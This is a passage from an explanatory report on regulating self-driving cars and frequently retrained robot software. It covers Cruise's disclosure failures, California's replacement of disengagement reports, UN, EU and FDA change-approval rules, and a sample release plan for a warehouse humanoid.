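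Cruise might have lost its permits even with full disclosure, since one of the DMV's two reasons concerned only the car's behaviour. But disclosure would have spared it the penalties and let the state act sooner.

The settlement with NHTSA also included a good template for reporting on software that keeps changing. The *Consent Order* required Cruise to file reports every 90 days for two years, summarising each material software update, giving vehicle numbers and mileage by postcode, and listing known traffic violations even if police hadn't issued a ticket. Cruise also had to say which safety results would make it expand or cut back its service. Robot regulators could ask every company for the same information, without waiting for one to file a false report.

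### Why California stopped counting disengagements

For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, moments when the automated driving switched off or a human took over. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited this requirement to cases where the technology failed or safe operation required a takeover. Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

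In 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. Baidu ranked higher, but six disengagements are too few to support that ranking. The 95% range for Baidu's true rate runs from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000, which includes Waymo's figure. The companies also drove on different roads.

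Companies could also interpret the definition of a disengagement differently. If a test driver took over near a cyclist and a simulation later showed that the car would have stopped, one company might report the takeover and another might not. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's president, wrote in 2020 that it was a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for the public. Waymo said the same year that disengagements gave no useful insight into its cars' abilities. The criticism was sound, though both companies had an interest in how the public judged them.

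The disengagement count also rewarded bad testing practices. A test driver who took over early made the company look worse, so the company had a reason to encourage drivers to wait. It could also improve its figure by testing on easy roads, where it would learn less. Koopman has warned that pressure to avoid disengagements can make road testing more dangerous. How often companies gave in to that pressure isn't known. Tesla avoided the rankings for years because it classed Full Self-Driving as driver assistance and reported no autonomous test miles.

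California replaced the reports in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7*, companies testing self-driving cars must now report several kinds of event.

| Report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the software from driving reliably. Companies can't omit a case because a simulation predicts no harm. |
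| Immobilisations | A driverless car gets stuck and a person has to move it. The company states how long it was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether others from its fleet were stuck within 50 metres. |
| Hard braking | Sudden braking while the software is driving |
| Miles | The distance each car drives autonomously |
| Crashes | The full report that the company sends to NHTSA |

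The immobilisation reports would have captured much of what went wrong in the San Francisco power cut. System failures are a weaker measure for learned software, because if a car steers towards a cyclist while every component is working normally, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV also no longer requires reports of precautionary takeovers, although a rise in these might be the first sign of a regression. The companies proposed this narrower measure. For robots, it would be better to report every intervention with its reason, alongside the hours worked and the type of task, so that nobody has to rely on a single total.

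### California's permits and retrained software

California also requires companies to submit a safety case that covers the safety of the AI itself. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require a company to modify its permit, including higher speeds, new areas, different hours and a new vehicle model. An outsider could see most of these changes, but a retrained policy can behave very differently while driving the same cars on the same streets at the same hours.

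The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* requires the maker of an ordinary-sized car to update its safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles to amend a permit for commercial service. That is enough testing to find common problems, but it gives little evidence about injuries. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car would average about 0.09 such crashes in 25,000 miles. Even a car ten times as dangerous would have a 39% chance of finishing the test without one. The maker therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case to show that the car is safe.

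The same rules also treat outdated software as a danger. A company that sells or leases self-driving cars must keep them from driving autonomously until they have installed the safety updates it has validated and released. A robot maker could apply this rule to a household robot whose owner ignores an update that fixes its grip on hot pans. The robot would then need a safe way to stop working until the owner installs the update.

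### What Waymo and Tesla let outsiders check

Waymo and Tesla both publish more safety data than the law requires, but outsiders can check much more of Waymo's.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety figure | Crashes per million driverless miles, compared with human drivers in the same areas | Average distance between collisions with supervised Full Self-Driving in use |
| Who prevents crashes | The software, with occasional remote advice | The software and the person at the wheel |
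| Individual crashes | A downloadable list that outsiders can match to NHTSA's reports | No comparable list for supervised driving |
| Main gap | No crash rates for each software version | No crash rates for each software version, and too little detail to reproduce the comparison |

Waymo's data let IIHS researchers count its crashes independently. Tesla's robotaxis would provide better evidence than its supervised cars, but in 2025 Tesla had NHTSA withhold its descriptions of robotaxi crashes from the public, while Waymo's were available.

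NHTSA has long invited companies to publish voluntary safety assessments. But Covington notes that these have tended to be general descriptions and that the agency doesn't approve them or comment on them.

### How law handles a product that changes after approval

Product approval traditionally assumes that the product on sale is the same as the one tested. UN Regulation No. 156 adapts approval to vehicle software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any system that an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to ask the authority for an extension or a new approval. An identification number links the software in the car to the approval. The European Union has applied these rules to all new vehicles since July 2024.

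This works well when a change is easy to classify, such as a new music app, which doesn't affect the brakes. Retraining a driving network is harder to classify because it can affect almost anything the car does. An employee of the company that wants to release the change is also the first to judge whether it matters.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor cars in service and report critical incidents to the approval authority. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation covering automated driving more broadly. It would require a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, and continued reporting once the cars are in use.

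The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards from any evolution the maker intends and can foresee. If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it.

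It is less clear how these rules apply to a robot that doesn't learn by itself but receives a newly trained policy every week, though a worker beside it faces the same change either way. Under the regulation, a later change counts as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment, only if the maker didn't foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. A maker might claim that it planned every retraining, but that would make sense only if the plan specified what could change and by how much.

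The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring such a plan. For high-risk systems that keep learning, a change doesn't need a fresh assessment if it was "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appears in the technical documentation. The Act also requires makers to guard against feedback loops, or "biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The warehouse robot whose skill with plastic bags declined after staff began carrying most of them was in such a loop. These duties, like the Act's incident-reporting duty, won't apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028.

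### Approving future changes in advance

US medical regulation has a more developed method. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In its 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
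- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 90% of strokes in a test set the engineers never train on. Under the plan, the company could release an update that finds 93% without another application, but couldn't release an update that finds 88%. Using the software to look for tumours would need a separate review.

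The method suits robots less well than software that reads medical scans, which gives a narrow answer that engineers can compare with a known diagnosis. A robot chooses among countless movements, and an update could bring its elbow closer to someone's face without changing its success rate. A plan for a robot therefore has to limit how it moves as well as how often it fails.

### A sample plan for the warehouse humanoid

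Suppose an independent assessor has approved the hypothetical warehouse humanoid for carrying boxes and bags, and its maker wants to release a retrained policy each month. The assessor and the maker could agree on the following plan.

| | Allowed without a new review | Test | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | New recordings from approved sites | Check the source of every recording, and keep test sites out of training. | Data from homes or from another robot model |
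| Tasks | Better handling of approved boxes and bags | Move 1,200 boxes and 400 bags. | Any new task or type of object |
| Success | Up to 1.5 percentage points below the originally approved version | Use the same boxes and bags. | A larger fall with either |
| Movement | New paths within the approved limits on speed, force and distance | Send 3,000 dangerous commands with dummies in place of people. | Any looser limit, or a change to the stopping controller |
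| Harm | Fewer than 1 harmful event in 10,000 tasks | Complete 62,000 supervised tasks without harm. | A serious injury, or two failed candidates in a row |
| Hardware | Identical replacement parts | Recalibrate the robot. | A new gripper or camera position |

Comparing each update with the original version prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose the original succeeds with 98.0% of boxes, and the next three updates score 97.4%, 96.9% and 96.3%. No update is more than 0.6 points worse than the one before, but the third is 1.7 points below the original and triggers a review. If the plan required comparison only with the previous version, the decline could continue without triggering a review.

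The number of supervised tasks is higher than the 37,000 in the earlier release rule because the maker now plans twelve releases a year. If it may test two candidates for each, an unsafe policy has 24 chances to pass by luck. To keep the total risk for the year at 5%, each candidate needs

n = −ln(0.05/24) × 10,000 ≈ 62,000

tasks without harm. Twenty robots would need just over ten days to complete them. The longer test would also raise the chance of rejecting a policy that causes harm only once in 100,000 tasks from 31% to 46%, so the maker might reasonably decide to release less often.

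The plan also needs an exception for emergencies. If the maker discovers that its robots are hurting people, it should be able to tighten a limit or withdraw a task immediately and tell the assessor afterwards. A newly trained policy shouldn't qualify for this exception, because it could introduce new faults.

No US agency approves the behaviour of general-purpose robots before sale. An American maker could still agree on a plan like this with a customer, an insurer or an outside certifier, but nobody could force it to.

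### Humanoid standards in late 2026

An assessor would have few standards for humanoid robots to work from. ISO revised its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025, but the revision doesn't settle how a two-legged robot should keep its balance near people. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. The separate ISO standard for balancing robots in workplaces is still a draft.

In 2025 the engineering organisation IEEE published a study of gaps in humanoid standards. It recommended work on classifying humanoids, measuring their stability and making them safe around people. In early 2026 China announced a national framework for humanoid standards that includes safety and ethics. A framework mainly sets out which standards to write, so a robot can't be tested against it.

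Companies can still certify parts of a humanoid, such as its battery or emergency-stop circuit. These certificates are useful, but a buyer could easily mistake one for proof that the robot behaves safely. A battery certificate stays valid when the maker retrains the policy, but it doesn't cover what the robot does with its hands. Buyers should ask which hardware, software version and tasks each certificate covers.

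### The case for and against fuller disclosure

The main argument for fuller disclosure is that people near these robots bear risks they can't judge. A warehouse worker can learn over several years how a forklift behaves, but retraining may change a robot's behavior overnight. If the maker published each version's tasks, hours near people, incidents and known weaknesses, workers would know what had changed, and outside researchers could look for regressions the maker had missed.

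Companies reply that disclosure gives away trade secrets, and training methods and detailed test scenarios can be valuable to competitors. California therefore asks for a description of the safety case and its evidence rather than every underlying file. When companies objected that outside reviewers might leak their secrets, the DMV said it would bind those reviewers by contract, according to Covington. This protects the companies, but the public still has to rely on reviewers whose work it can't see.

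People may well also misuse the numbers, as they did with disengagements. Publishing less wouldn't solve this, because people would compare companies using viral videos and selective press releases. Regulators could instead publish the hours and type of work beside each count, and decline to rank companies when the numbers are too small.

The hardest objection to disclosure is that it can hurt honest companies. After the Cruise crash, one executive told a colleague "we are under siege", and the company put its early efforts into defending itself against the news coverage. A maker that looks carefully for near misses will find more of them, and could lose customers to one that barely looks. If reporting a fault can shut down the whole fleet, managers also have a strong reason to describe the fault as vaguely as possible.

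Smaller penalties for companies that report problems honestly would help. California can now restrict a fleet's size, area or hours without suspending its permit, so a company that admits a problem on freeways doesn't have to lose its city service. US prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal investigation and cooperating. Regulators of robots could go further by promising not to fine a company for a near miss it reports promptly and completely, while keeping the power to stop the dangerous task until a fix works.
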